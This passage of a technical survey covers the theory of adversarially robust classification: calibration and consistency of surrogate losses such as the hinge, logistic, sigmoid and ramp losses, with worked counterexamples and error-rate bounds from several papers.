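The sigmoid is the only loss in the table that is calibrated at this shift, and it does worse than the hinge loss on seven of the nine pairs. The logistic loss performed poorly even without an adversary, with an ordinary error of 22.8% on 0 vs 1, against 3.8% for the hinge loss and 1.2% for the ramp. A fair test of the theorem would rerun the ramp with a shift near 1.

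### Classifiers that may abstain

In medicine or finance, a classifier that can decline to answer may be worth more than one that always guesses. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, extended the analysis to linear classifiers of this kind. The classifier abstains when its score is between −b and b, and abstaining costs d, which is less than 1/2. A wrong answer costs 1. As before, the adversary's effect is to shift the loss to the right by ε, which gives

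(1 − d) if the margin is below −b + ε, plus d if the margin is at most b + ε.

If the score is between −(b − ε) and b − ε, the classifier now abstains whatever the adversary does and incurs a loss of d. At η = 1/2 this is the best outcome, since either label is wrong half the time. A calibrated loss must therefore have its lowest conditional risk near score 0, which reverses the requirement from the earlier theorem.

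Shah and colleagues prove that differentiable convex losses and losses with a quasi-concave conditional risk both fail when the classifier can abstain. A quasi-concave risk is lowest at an end of the range of scores, so minimising it at η = 1/2 produces a confident answer where the classifier should abstain. The shifted ramp loss fails for this reason, although the same quasi-concavity lets it pass when there is no option to abstain.

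As candidates they propose losses with two steps instead of one, so that there is a middle level for abstaining. The shifted double sigmoid loss is

2d·σ(m − τ − b) + 2(1 − d)·σ(m − τ + b),

where m is the margin and σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(μa)), with μ setting the steepness. The shifted double ramp loss puts two ramps in the same places. Shah and colleagues conjecture that both are calibrated for suitable τ and μ, and support this with plots of the conditional risk. They offer no proof.

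The plots check a condition that seems to be wrong. The paper's characterisation requires the minimum of the conditional risk to move from the abstention zone at η = 1/2 to a score beyond b + ε for every η above 1/2. With d = 0.2 and η = 0.54, abstaining has an expected loss of 0.2 and the better prediction has one of 0.46, so the classifier should still abstain. The minimum should move at η = 1 − d, which is 0.8 here, and this agrees with the optimal rule the paper quotes. The plots for d = 0.2 show the minimum at the far right at η = 0.54, so the double sigmoid and double ramp are not calibrated at those settings.

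Convex losses are still not calibrated after the correction. At η = 1 − d, abstaining and answering have the same expected target loss. The minimisers of a convex risk form an interval, so a calibrated convex loss would need that interval to reach from the abstention zone to the scores beyond b + ε. The interval would then include the scores in between, where the adversary can turn an abstention into an answer or the reverse, and the expected target loss is higher there.

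Shah and colleagues also trained classifiers with both losses on synthetic two-dimensional data. With the double sigmoid, an abstention cost of d = 0.2, no adversarial examples in training and an attack of radius 0.2 at test time, raising the shift from 0 to 0.25 lowered the average cost from 0.484 to 0.275. The classifier went from abstaining on 41% of inputs to 83%, and its accuracy on the rest fell from 31% to 11%. Abstaining on every input would have given an average cost of 0.2. At all three abstention costs they tried, none of their classifiers did better than abstaining on every input.

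## Points on a circle and on two segments: calibrated losses that still pick the wrong line

In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Bao and colleagues explained calibration as meaning that "minimization of the former implies minimization of the latter", where the former is the surrogate and the latter the adversarial 0-1 loss. That describes consistency, which calibration does not guarantee for linear classifiers. Awasthi and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a theorem and two simulations in the plane. In the simulations, a linear classifier is a line through the origin, described by the angle β of its weight vector w = (cos β, sin β). They found the best angle for each loss by searching a grid, using ten million random points to estimate each average. No training algorithm was involved, so the failures below come from the losses.

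### The circle

The inputs are spread evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Points in the right half have the label +1, and points in the lower left quarter have the label −1. In the upper left quarter, the label is −1 with probability 3/4 and +1 with probability 1/4. The adversary's radius is ε = √2/2 ≈ 0.707, which is large compared with the circle's radius.

This adversary can flip the prediction unless the input lies within 45° of w or −w. These arcs cover half the circle, so every line has a robust error of at least 0.5. The line at β = 45° achieves exactly 0.5, because every point on the arc around w is labeled +1 and every point on the opposite arc is labeled −1. At smaller angles, the opposite arc reaches into the noisy quarter, where some labels are +1.

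| | Angle β (radians) | Angle β (degrees) | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best line | 0.7855 | 45.0 | 0.5000 |
| Hinge | 0.1420 | 8.1 | 0.5257 |
| Logistic | 0.1414 | 8.1 | 0.5258 |
| Sigmoid | 0.1320 | 7.6 | 0.5261 |
| Ramp | 0.1288 | 7.4 | 0.5263 |

All four losses, each with a shift of 0.2, give nearly the same wrong line. Its angle is off by 37°, but this raises the robust error by only about 2.6 points. Without an adversary, the line at 8° is also better, with an error of about 10% against 25% for the line at 45°.

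The angles follow from a short calculation. Let D(a) = φ(−a) − φ(a), the extra loss for being wrong rather than right when the score has size a. Turning w counterclockwise by a small amount has the same effect as turning the labels clockwise, so the average loss changes only at the three places on the circle where the label probabilities jump. Near 90° and 270° the scores have size sin β and the loss rises. Near 180° the scores have size cos β and the loss falls. The jumps at 90° and 270° are 3/4 and 1, and the one at 180° is 1/4, so the average loss levels off when

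7·D(sin β) = D(cos β).

On this circle, the shifted hinge loss always equals 1.2 minus the margin, so D(a) = 2a and tan β = 1/7, which gives β = 0.1419. For the robust 0-1 loss, D(a) is 1 when a exceeds ε and 0 otherwise. Turning w from 8° to 45° therefore adds no robust error near 90° and 270°, because the adversary already causes errors there, and reduces it near 180°. The surrogates penalize wrong answers at small scores even where the adversary would have caused an error anyway.

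Calibration cannot prevent this because it compares a classifier with the best one at each input separately. For any single input, some w points straight at it or straight away from it, so the lowest conditional robust error is 0 on three quarters of the circle and 1/4 on the rest. These minima average 0.0625, but the best single line averages 0.5. A line comes close to the minimum at only a few inputs, so calibration gives no guarantee on most of the circle. A simulation in the 2020 paper had suggested otherwise. Awasthi and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a formula based on the assumption that the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest conditional error at every input.

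The ramp's row in the table needs a correction. The final appendix gives the ramp's shift as 0.92, but an earlier version by Awasthi and colleagues gives 0.2, and only 0.2 reproduces the angle in the table. The calibration test at this radius requires a shift between about 0.29 and 1.71, so a ramp with a shift of 0.2 fails it. The conclusion still holds, because a shift of 0.92 passes the test and gives a worse line, at β = 0.077 with a robust error of about 0.528. The sigmoid loss is calibrated at any positive shift, so its row needs no correction.

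### No continuous loss works for every distribution

Awasthi and colleagues prove that no continuous function of the margin is consistent for linear classifiers over all data distributions, whether or not training is adversarial. Their proof generalises the circle example. The noisy arc now runs from an angle σ to 180°, the perturbation radius is ε = cos(σ/2), and the best line is at β = σ/2. At that line, the slope of the average surrogate is proportional to φ(−ε) − φ(ε), so if φ(−ε) > φ(ε), the average surrogate falls as w turns away from the best line. The remaining losses, with φ(−a) = φ(a) for every a, fail on a circle whose upper half is positive and whose lower half is negative, where every line has the same average surrogate loss.

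The proof does not cover adversarial training with the ramp loss φ_ρ. At a fixed ε, the circle rules out only losses with φ(−ε) ≠ φ(ε). Adversarial training with the ramp uses φ_ρ(margin − ε), which equals 1 at margins of both −ε and ε, and minimising it on this circle gives the right line.

Two inputs are enough to show that the theorem still holds for this loss. Let ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1. The input is (0.2, 0) with probability 0.6 and (−0.9, 0) with probability 0.4, and the label is always +1. With w = (1, 0), the classifier is robustly right on the first input and wrong on the second, so its robust error is 0.4. With w = (−1, 0), the robust error is 0.6. But the average adversarial ramp loss is 0.94 for the first classifier and 0.68 for the second, because the first classifier gets its correct input right by a robust margin of only 0.1, while the second does so by 0.8. For a narrower ramp,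 moving the first input closer to distance 0.1 from the decision boundary has the same effect.

### The segments

The second simulation removes the noisy labels and the huge radius, either of which might have caused the failure in the first. It sets ε = 0.1 and makes the labels certain. Positive inputs lie evenly on a vertical segment from (0.109, 0) to (0.109, 0.994), and negative inputs lie on its reflection through the origin. The line with w = (1, 0) gives every input a margin of 0.109, just more than the adversary can remove, so its robust error is 0.

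None of the usual losses picks the right line. The hinge and ramp losses both give a line at 77.6°, with a robust error of 0.0781. The sigmoid loss reaches 0.0777 and the logistic loss 0.0763, at almost the same angle. At an angle β the margins are 0.109·cos β + z·sin β, where z is the height on the positive segment. Tilting w raises most of these margins, and at 77.6° their average is 0.509, but inputs at the end of the segment nearest the horizontal axis have a margin of only 0.023. The hinge and ramp losses are linear over this range, so minimising them maximises the average margin, and larger margins at one end offset smaller margins at the other. A calibrated ramp with a shift of 0.92 gives the same line.

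Awasthi and colleagues then tried two losses suited to this case. The first is convex, max(0, 0.05 − margin), and they report a robust error of 0.0111 for it, at 30°. That figure depends on which of several tied lines one picks, because the loss is zero for every line whose margins are all at least 0.05. These include the perfect line, the line at 30°, and a line tilted about 3.4° the other way that has a robust error of 85%.

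The second is the ρ-margin loss φ_ρ with ρ = 0.109, and minimizing it gives a robust error of 0. The average loss is zero only if every margin is at least 0.109, which only w = (1, 0) achieves. In training on finite samples, the robust error with this loss shrank as the sample size grew, but with the standard ramp loss it did not.

The next table shows what other widths would do on the same segments, from the formula for the margins.

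| Width ρ | Angle that minimises the average loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | any from −3.4° to 62.7° | 0 to 85% |
| 0.109 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40° | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 66° | 6.2% |
| 1 | 78° | 7.9% |

A width below ε fails the calibration test, and here it gives both robust and fragile lines zero loss. If ρ is much larger than 0.109, no line brings the loss to zero, and minimising it again trades small margins for large ones. Every width in the table greater than 0.1 is calibrated, but the robust error is zero only up to a width of about 0.138.

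In this example, φ_ρ succeeds because of the margin at which it reaches zero, not because it is bounded. The convex loss max(0, 0.109 − margin) is unbounded, and it is also zero only at w = (1, 0).

### Conditions that restore consistency

Awasthi and colleagues prove that a calibrated loss is consistent on distributions that meet two realisability conditions:

- some allowed classifier has zero robust error;
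- some allowed classifier reaches the lowest average surrogate loss that any function at all could reach.

The second condition is that one classifier is optimal for the surrogate at essentially every input. A classifier whose average surrogate loss is close to the minimum is then also close to the minimum at nearly every input, and calibration applies there. On the segments, φ_ρ can be brought to zero when the choice of function is unrestricted, so the condition requires a line that also brings it to zero, which is possible only if ρ ≤ 0.109. Calibration adds the lower bound, giving 0.1 < ρ ≤ 0.109. The surrogate works for a wider range of ρ than this, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

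The first condition is weaker for linear classifiers. Some line must match the lowest robust error that any function can achieve, but that error need not be zero.

Awasthi and colleagues also state a version for adversarial training with φ_ρ, covering any set of classifiers that contains the negative of each of its members, such as multi-layer neural networks. Its conditions are too weak as written, because they require a small φ_ρ only on unperturbed inputs. The segments with ρ = 0.109 satisfy these conditions, yet the adversarial ramp loss averages 0.917 for the perfect line and 0.110 for a line at 45°, which minimises the loss and has a robust error of 3.3%. The proof assumes that what holds at almost every input also holds at its perturbed copies, but those copies may never occur in the data. A sound version would require a classifier whose worst-case margin is at least ρ at essentially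 every input, which on the segments means ρ ≤ 0.009.

These conditions are hard to meet with real data. Awasthi and colleagues note that networks trained in practice are much less accurate on adversarial inputs than on unaltered ones.

### What is left of calibration

Bao and colleagues accepted the main criticism and, in their corrigendum, withdrew the consistency claim. Awasthi and colleagues say that the corrigendum followed comments they had sent, and that it does not seem to address all of those comments fully. They also conclude that some of the earlier calibration results have no significance, because those results do not guarantee consistency.

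Calibration is still necessary for consistency. If all the data share a single input, the average loss is the conditional risk at that input, so consistency and calibration coincide. Minimizing a loss that is not calibrated can therefore give the wrong classifier on at least one distribution, however much data there is.

For linear classifiers, though, minimising any continuous loss gives the wrong line on some distribution, even if the loss is calibrated. Calibration matters most when labels are noisy but a line is still the best possible classifier. One example is the input with a coin-toss label, where every score ties under the hinge loss. If that input is at distance 1 from the origin and ε = 0.1, φ_ρ with ρ = 0.5 meets the relaxed conditions, so minimising it gives a robust line. When labels are certain, a convex loss does just as well if it is zero only at margins above ε and some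 line brings it to zero.

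## All classifiers allowed: which losses are consistent

A linear classifier fails on the circle and the segments because all its scores depend on one angle. Large neural networks are far more flexible, and in the limiting case the classifier may be any measurable function, which excludes only functions too irregular to average. For two classes, it is known exactly which losses are consistent in this case. The ramp loss φ_ρ and the sigmoid loss with any positive shift are consistent for every data distribution, but no convex loss is. Convex losses fail only on some distributions, and the optimal robust classifier determines which ones.

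### Calibration without a non-robust band

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, asked which losses are calibrated for the robust error when the classifier may be any function. Such a classifier can give every point within ε of an input x the same score, so the adversary gains nothing by moving x. The lowest conditional risk at x is therefore the same with an adversary as without one. There is also no longer a fixed band of non-robust scores. A linear classifier with unit weights is robust at x only if its score exceeds ε in absolute value, but an unrestricted classifier only needs a score that keeps its sign throughout the ball of radius ε around x.

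Meunier and colleagues prove that a continuous loss φ can be calibrated for the robust error only if

- it is calibrated for the ordinary error, and
- the score 0 does not minimise (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2, the conditional risk at η = 1/2.

These conditions are also sufficient if φ is non-increasing and strictly decreasing near 0. A single δ then works for every input and every η.

To see why the condition on the score 0 is necessary, suppose both labels are equally likely at x. Let the classifier give x the score −1/n and every other point the score 1/n. For either label, the adversary can find a score of the wrong sign, so the conditional surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows. If φ(0) is the lowest possible risk, these classifiers are nearly optimal for the surrogate when n is large. But their conditional robust error is 1, while a constant classifier achieves 1/2.

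If the score 0 is not a minimiser, a nearly optimal classifier cannot take both signs in the ball. Its positive and negative scores there would both have to be close to minimisers, and therefore well away from 0. The adversary would then use the negative score against the label +1 and the positive score against the label −1, which would raise the conditional risk by a fixed amount.

Bounded losses are not automatically safe. The plain sigmoid loss is symmetric, so every score, including 0, ties at η = 1/2. Meunier and colleagues break the tie with a shift. A shifted odd loss has the form

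φ(α) = λ + ψ(α − τ), with τ > 0,

where ψ is odd (ψ(−α) = −ψ(α)), continuous, decreasing and strictly decreasing near 0, and the constant λ keeps the loss from going negative. The conditional risk at η = 1/2 is above λ at score 0 and returns to λ as the score grows in either direction. Every shifted odd loss is calibrated at every ε.

This test is much easier to pass than the one for linear classifiers. The ramp of width 2 with a shift of 0.5 passes this test but fails the linear one at ε = 0.1.

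### Is a score of exactly zero a mistake?

Bao et al. and Awasthi et al. count a score of 0 as a mistake for either label. Meunier et al. argue that this convention is unsuitable for studying consistency. Suppose there is no adversary and all the data sit at one input, where both labels are equally likely. Any classifier with a nonzero score there has an error of 1/2. A score of 0 minimises every convex loss, but its error under this convention is 1. No convex loss would then be consistent even for ordinary classification, which contradicts the standard theory. Meunier et al. therefore assign the score 0 to the label +1, which reduces its error to 1/2.

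For linear classifiers with unit weights and ε > 0, the convention for counting a score of 0 makes no difference, because an input with that score is on the decision boundary, where the adversary can reach both signs. The convention matters for the classifier that scores 0 everywhere, because an adversary cannot change its answer. At an input whose two labels are equally likely, this classifier's robust error is 1 under one convention and 1/2 under the other. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues' proof that convex losses fail for larger sets of classifiers assumes that the set contains this classifier.

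The conclusion still holds for most sets of interest. If a set contains some bounded classifier f that changes sign within ε of the input, along with its scaled-down copies f/n, those copies also show that convex losses are not calibrated. As n grows, their scores shrink towards 0, so their convex loss approaches its minimum at η = 1/2, but the adversary can still change the sign of the scores. The objection therefore affects the proofs and the theory without an adversary, but convex losses are not calibrated for the robust error under either convention.

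### The criterion for consistency

Meunier and colleagues came close to a consistency theorem. They considered odd losses, shifted or not, that fall from 1 at very negative margins to 0 at very positive ones, and proved that the lowest average adversarial loss equals the lowest robust error on every distribution. One half of the proof replaces the scores of a nearly optimal robust classifier with a or −a, for some large a, so that the loss is at most 1 where the classifier fails and close to 0 elsewhere. The other half uses a minimax theorem by Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog (2021), which shows that the lowest robust error equals the highest error an adversary can force when it moves the data before the learner chooses a classifier.

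The plain sigmoid loss has equal minima but is not even calibrated, so equal minima do not imply consistency. Meunier and colleagues proved only that minimising a loss with equal minima gives a classifier that does well against an optimal attack chosen in advance. An adversary who reacts to the classifier might still do more damage. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that a positive shift prevents this.

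Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, confirmed the conjecture with a more general theorem. Let φ be continuous, non-negative and never increasing, with a limit of 0 at large margins. Adversarial training with φ is consistent for every data distribution exactly when

the lowest value of (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2 over all α is below φ(0).

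Neither ε nor the norm appears in the condition. The table applies it to the losses discussed so far.

| Loss | Lowest value of (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2 | φ(0) | Consistent for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Ramp of width 2, τ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid, τ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | yes |
| Ramp of width 2, τ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | yes |
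| ρ-margin loss φ_ρ, any ρ > 0 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |

No convex loss satisfies the consistency condition, because φ(α) + φ(−α) is lowest at α = 0 when φ is convex. The condition holds exactly when, for some a > 0, every score that minimises the conditional risk, at any η, is at least a away from 0. For φ_ρ this distance is ρ, and for the shifted sigmoid the minimisers are infinite.

The proof uses this gap. By the minimax theorem, some attack that moves each class's data by at most ε maximizes the lowest loss a learner can achieve in response. If a sequence of classifiers approaches the minimum average adversarial loss, it must also approach the minimum ordinary surrogate loss on the attacked data. The classifiers' scores therefore stay outside some interval from −c to c on nearly all of that data.

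Suppose an input x with label +1 has an attacked copy that scores above c, while some point within ε of x scores 0 or less. The loss at the worst perturbation of x is at least φ(0), but the loss at the attacked copy is below φ(c), which is lower than φ(0) by a fixed amount. Near the minimum, these two losses must agree on almost all the data, so the proportion of such inputs tends to 0. The robust error therefore approaches the ordinary error on the attacked data, which the sequence also minimises. Without the gap, scores can shrink towards 0, where the losses for right and wrong answers can differ only slightly.

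### How a convex loss goes wrong

Suppose two equally likely classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius ε. No classifier has an error below 1/2, and a constant classifier has a robust error of exactly 1/2. Now let the classifier's score be +1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The adversary can move any input to the centre, where the score is positive, or to a nearby point where it is negative. It can therefore cause an error whichever label the input has, so the robust error is 1 for every n.

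At every input the worst-case loss is φ(−1/n), which for the logistic loss is 1.313 at n = 1, 0.744 at n = 10 and 0.698 at n = 100. The lowest possible average is 0.693, so the sequence approaches the minimum logistic loss while its robust error remains twice the optimum. Under φ_ρ, the same classifiers have an average loss of 1 for every n, and the minimum is 0.5. A continuous function with a small positive bump at the centre would work in place of the isolated point.

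The classifier that scores 0 everywhere attains the minimum logistic loss in this example, and its robust error is 1/2 if a score of 0 always means the same class. Comparing exact minimisers therefore misses the failure, which appears only in sequences of classifiers whose loss approaches the minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) had compared minimisers in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* and concluded that, for data with a probability density, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent with one. The uniform distribution on a ball has a density, so their 2023 paper refutes that claim.

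### A bound for the ramp loss

Consistency does not determine how quickly the robust error falls as the surrogate loss falls. For φ_ρ, this relationship can be stated briefly using R(f) for the robust error of f, R_ρ(f) for its average adversarial ramp loss, and R* and R_ρ* for their lowest values.

1. φ_ρ is never below the 0-1 loss, so R(f) ≤ R_ρ(f) for every f. It follows that R* ≤ R_ρ*.
2. Take a classifier with the lowest robust error and replace its scores with ρ where it answers +1 and −ρ where it answers −1. Wherever it is robustly correct, its worst-case margin is now ρ and its ramp loss is 0. Elsewhere the ramp loss is 1. Its average ramp loss therefore equals R*, which gives R_ρ* ≤ R*.
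3. The two minima are equal, and subtracting them from the inequality in step 1 gives

R(f) − R* ≤ R_ρ(f) − R_ρ*.

Frank and Niles-Weed state this inequality with a constant of 1 for every width ρ, but they use the minimax theorem to prove that the two minima are equal. If the average adversarial ramp loss is within 0.05 of its minimum, the robust error is within 5 percentage points of its minimum. The width doesn't matter because the classifier can multiply all its scores by a constant, and doubling them has the same effect as halving ρ.

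The inequality requires the loss at the true worst perturbation. An attack that misses that perturbation underestimates R_ρ(f), and the bound then fails to cover the real error.

### When convex losses are consistent

Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem requires a loss to be consistent on every distribution, and their counterexample uses labels that carry no information. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) studied which individual distributions make losses inconsistent. The adversarial Bayes classifier is the classifier with the lowest robust error. If a loss fails the criterion but is consistent without an adversary, then for data with a density it is consistent with an adversary exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is essentially unique. This result covers the hinge, logistic and plain sigmoid losses.

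"Essentially" needs a definition, because two classifiers that differ at a single point can have very different robust errors, as the ball shows. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) represents each classifier by the set of inputs it labels +1. Two optimal classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set between their intersection and their union is also optimal. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

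In one of her examples, inputs between −0.25 and 0.25 have the label −1 and make up 10% of the data. The other inputs, which extend to −1 and 1, have the label +1. At ε = 0.15, predicting +1 everywhere is optimal, with a robust error of 10%. Predicting −1 on any part of the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is just as good, because the adversary can push every −1 input out of that interval and cannot push any +1 input into it. All these classifiers are equivalent, so their differences do not stop convex losses from being consistent here. They can still differ in ordinary error, which falls from 10% to 6% if the classifier predicts −1 on the whole interval.

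A harmful difference can arise even in a simple example. Let the inputs be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, with the label +1 having probability 1/4 on the left half and 3/4 on the right. Without an adversary, the best classifier is unique and switches its prediction at 0. With an adversary and any ε up to 1/3, all classifiers that switch once between −ε and ε have the same robust error, 0.25 + 0.75ε, but they are not equivalent.

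At ε = 0.1, a sequence of classifiers can approach the minimum average adversarial hinge loss without approaching the optimal robust error of 32.5%. The nth classifier's score is −1 below −0.1, +1/n between −0.1 and 0, −1/n between 0 and 0.1, and +1 above 0.1. Its average adversarial hinge loss is 0.65 + 0.15/n, which approaches the minimum of 0.65 as n grows, but its robust error is 40% for every n. Under φ_ρ with ρ = 1, the average loss stays at 0.4, above its minimum of 0.325.

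The labels in this example satisfy Massart's condition comfortably, since no input is close to even odds. That condition makes the hinge loss calibrated for linear classifiers, but here the odds that matter are those after the attack. The best attack mixes the two classes near 0 until the labels there become a coin toss. Frank proves that for data with a density, uniqueness up to degeneracy holds exactly when such coin-toss regions have probability zero under the attack. Her one-dimensional examples show how much the answer depends on the data:

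| Data on the line | When the optimal robust classifier is unique |
|---|---|
| Two equally common bell curves with the same spread and different means | ε below half the distance between the means |
| Two equally common bell curves with the same mean and different spreads | every ε |
| Density (1+x)/6 for label −1 and (1−x)/3 for label +1, on −1 to 1 | every ε except about 0.225 |
| Even spread on −1 to 1, with probability 1/4 then 3/4 of label +1 | no ε above 0 |

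Frank observes that when one class is more common than the other, uniqueness often fails at only a few values of ε. She leaves open whether well-behaved data always have a unique optimum once ε is small enough. No general method exists for finding all the optimal classifiers in more than one dimension, so nobody can run this test on photographs.

Meunier and colleagues had already proved that if some classifier has zero robust error, every loss that is consistent without an adversary is also consistent with one. Such a classifier exists whenever the two classes are more than 2ε apart. This condition may apply to photographs. People can still recognise CIFAR-10 images after changes of 8/255, so a classifier with very low robust error presumably exists. If the two-class theory carries over, the low robust accuracy of real networks probably has little to do with the convexity of their training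 loss. How these results extend to more than two classes is an open problem.

### How fast the robust error falls

In 2025, Frank turned these consistency results into rates by bounding the excess robust error with a function of the excess surrogate loss. The bounds are weaker under weaker assumptions.

When zero robust error is achievable, the excess robust error is at most 1/φ(0) times the excess surrogate loss, because every input on which the classifier is not robust contributes at least φ(0) to the surrogate loss, whose minimum is 0. The factor 1/φ(0) is 1 for the hinge loss, 1.44 for the logistic loss and 2 for the plain sigmoid.

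The next bound applies when, under some best attack, the probability η of the label +1 stays at least a away from 1/2. The factor is then

2.618 / (φ(0) − C*(1/2 − a)),

where C*(η) is the lowest conditional risk at η and 2.618 is (3 + √5)/2. Take the example with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 again, but pull the two halves apart until they are at least 2ε from each other. The best attack then leaves the data where they are, so a = 1/4. The factor is about 5.2 for the hinge loss and 20 for the logistic loss. Without the gap between the halves, both losses are inconsistent at every ε above 0.

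Losses that pass the consistency criterion can use a = 0, which gives a bound for every distribution. For φ_ρ the factor is 5.2, much worse than the 1 derived above, though Frank notes that her constant may not be the best possible. For the sigmoid, a larger shift τ gives a better guarantee, with the factor falling from more than 10,000 at τ = 0.001 to about 21 at τ = 0.5 and 5.3 at τ = 5. However, a larger shift also weakens the gradient early in training, because the scores of an untrained network are often near 0, and the slope of the loss at 0 falls from 0.235 at τ = 0.5 to 0.0066 at τ = 5.

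The last bound covers convex losses whenever the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. For an excess hinge loss of z, set t = z/6. The excess robust error is then at most

6 · (t + min(1, √(−2e · H(t) · ln(2H(t))))),

where H(t) is the share of attacked data whose η lies within t of 1/2, rounded up to a concave function. The more data the attack pushes close to even odds, the weaker the bound. For two bell curves with the same spread, H grows in proportion to t, so the bound shrinks roughly like √z. The logistic loss needs a different t, which itself shrinks like √z, and its bound shrinks only like the fourth root of z. Both rates carry a logarithmic factor.

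The bound is too loose to use in practice, so the result is useful mainly as a proof that the error converges. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 1.4 apart, at ε = 0.1, the bound computed with Frank's estimate of H is informative (below 1) only when the excess hinge loss is below about 0.00035. She attributes part of the constant 6 to her method of proof and leaves the best possible bound as an open question.

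Frank also cites Justin Li and Matus Telgarsky (2023), who bounded the error of convex losses when the user can choose the threshold between the two classes instead of fixing it at 0. Choosing the threshold repairs both counterexamples. On the ball, a threshold of 0.5 turns the classifiers with scores of ±1/n (n above 2) into a constant classifier, with a robust error of 1/2. On the interval, the same threshold gives a single switch at 0.1 and lowers the robust error from 40% to the optimal 32.5%.

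### Why linear classifiers behave differently

No continuous function of the margin is consistent for linear classifiers on every distribution, and neither is adversarial training with φ_ρ. The proof for φ_ρ above does not apply to linear classifiers because step 2 replaces the best classifier's scores with ρ and −ρ, and no linear function takes only two values.

For the two segments with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.109, a linear score with the perfect vertical boundary has an average adversarial ramp loss of 0.917, because each input's worst-case margin is only 0.009. A classifier that scores 0.109 to the right of the same boundary and −0.109 to the left has a loss of 0. Both classifiers give the same answers, but only the second one's loss reflects that the answers are robust.

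For a restricted set of classifiers, step 1 still shows that the excess robust error is at most the excess ramp loss plus a shortfall, which is the set's lowest ramp loss minus its lowest robust error. With all functions allowed, the shortfall is 0. In the earlier example with two inputs on a line, the lowest ramp loss of any linear classifier is 0.68 and the lowest robust error is 0.4, so the shortfall is 0.28. Minimising the ramp loss there gives a robust error 0.2 above the lowest.

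Some of the newest results concern restricted sets of classifiers. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives bounds for adversarial training with φ_ρ over linear classifiers and over neural networks with one hidden layer. Such a bound has to allow for a shortfall, or the example with two inputs would contradict it. The paper also proves that no useful bound of this type exists for supremum-based convex losses or the supremum-based sigmoid, under mild assumptions that most sets of classifiers satisfy. This does not contradict Frank's bounds for convex losses, because hers depend on the data distribution. She leaves open whether her bounds could improve the results for restricted sets.

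Neural networks are more flexible than lines but less flexible than arbitrary functions. A large network with unrestricted weights can closely approximate a two-valued function, which makes the shortfall small. Some certificates require networks with Lipschitz constant 1, which cannot do this. The nearest ends of the two segments are 0.218 apart, but only 0.018 apart after the worst perturbations. If such a network has a single score, that score can therefore differ by at most 0.018 between the perturbed inputs. Their worst-case margins then average at most 0.009, the same as for the perfect line.

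## Linear classifiers trained on corrupted labels: the sigmoid loss against cross-entropy

Calibration and consistency describe what happens when a loss gets close to its minimum, but not whether a training algorithm gets it there. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) proves guarantees for the gradient steps used to train linear classifiers, even when an adversary corrupts some of the training labels. If OPT is the lowest robust error that any linear classifier achieves, the robust error after training is at most of order √OPT for cross-entropy and of order OPT for a sigmoid-shaped loss.

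OPT depends on ε and on the norm, and it includes inputs near the best classifier's boundary as well as those with corrupted labels. Zou and colleagues assume nothing about which labels the adversary changes, so the changes may be the most damaging ones.

### The two algorithms

For perturbations bounded in the ℓp norm, the matching length of the weights is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This is the ordinary length for ℓ2 perturbations and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞. As in the ℓ2 case worked out earlier, finding the worst perturbation takes no search. Its coordinates are

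δ_j = −εy · sign(w_j) · |w_j|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1),

and it lowers the margin to y(w·x) − ε‖w‖_q. Against ℓ∞ perturbations, every coordinate with a nonzero weight moves by exactly ε.

Plain adversarial training starts at w = 0. At each step it perturbs every training input by this formula and then takes one gradient step on the average loss, treating the perturbations as fixed. Zou and colleagues analyse it for convex losses such as cross-entropy.

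Projected stochastic adversarial training keeps the weights at ℓq length 1. Each step draws one new example, perturbs it, takes a gradient step on the loss of the normalised score, and moves the weights to the nearest vector of length 1. The loss is

exp(−z/s) for z above 0, and 2 − exp(z/s) otherwise,

where z is the worst-case margin. It falls from 2 to 0, equals 1 at z = 0, and has a slope of −exp(−|z|/s)/s. Zou and colleagues set the width s to ε.

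Both guarantees apply to at least one of the classifiers produced during training, though not necessarily the last. A user can identify such a classifier by computing each one's robust error on held-out data, which is easy for linear classifiers.

### What the bounds give at OPT = 1%

The table leaves out constants and, for cross-entropy, logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of input coordinates, and the examples use d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image.

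| Perturbation | Cross-entropy | At OPT = 1% | Sigmoidal loss | At OPT = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √OPT | 10% | OPT | 1% |
| ℓ∞ | d^(1/4)·√OPT + d^(1/2)·OPT | 81% | at most d^(1/4)·OPT | 5.3% |

The best weights have absolute values that sum to 1, and the dimension factor for the sigmoidal loss is d^(1/4) times the square root of their ℓ2 norm. The factor is 1 if all the weights have the same absolute value and d^(1/4) if only one is nonzero.

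The percentages show only how the bounds scale, because the hidden constants are large. For Gaussian data and ℓ2 perturbations, the constants in the proof for the sigmoidal loss give a bound of roughly 50 times OPT when OPT is very small, but the bound is vacuous when OPT is 1%.

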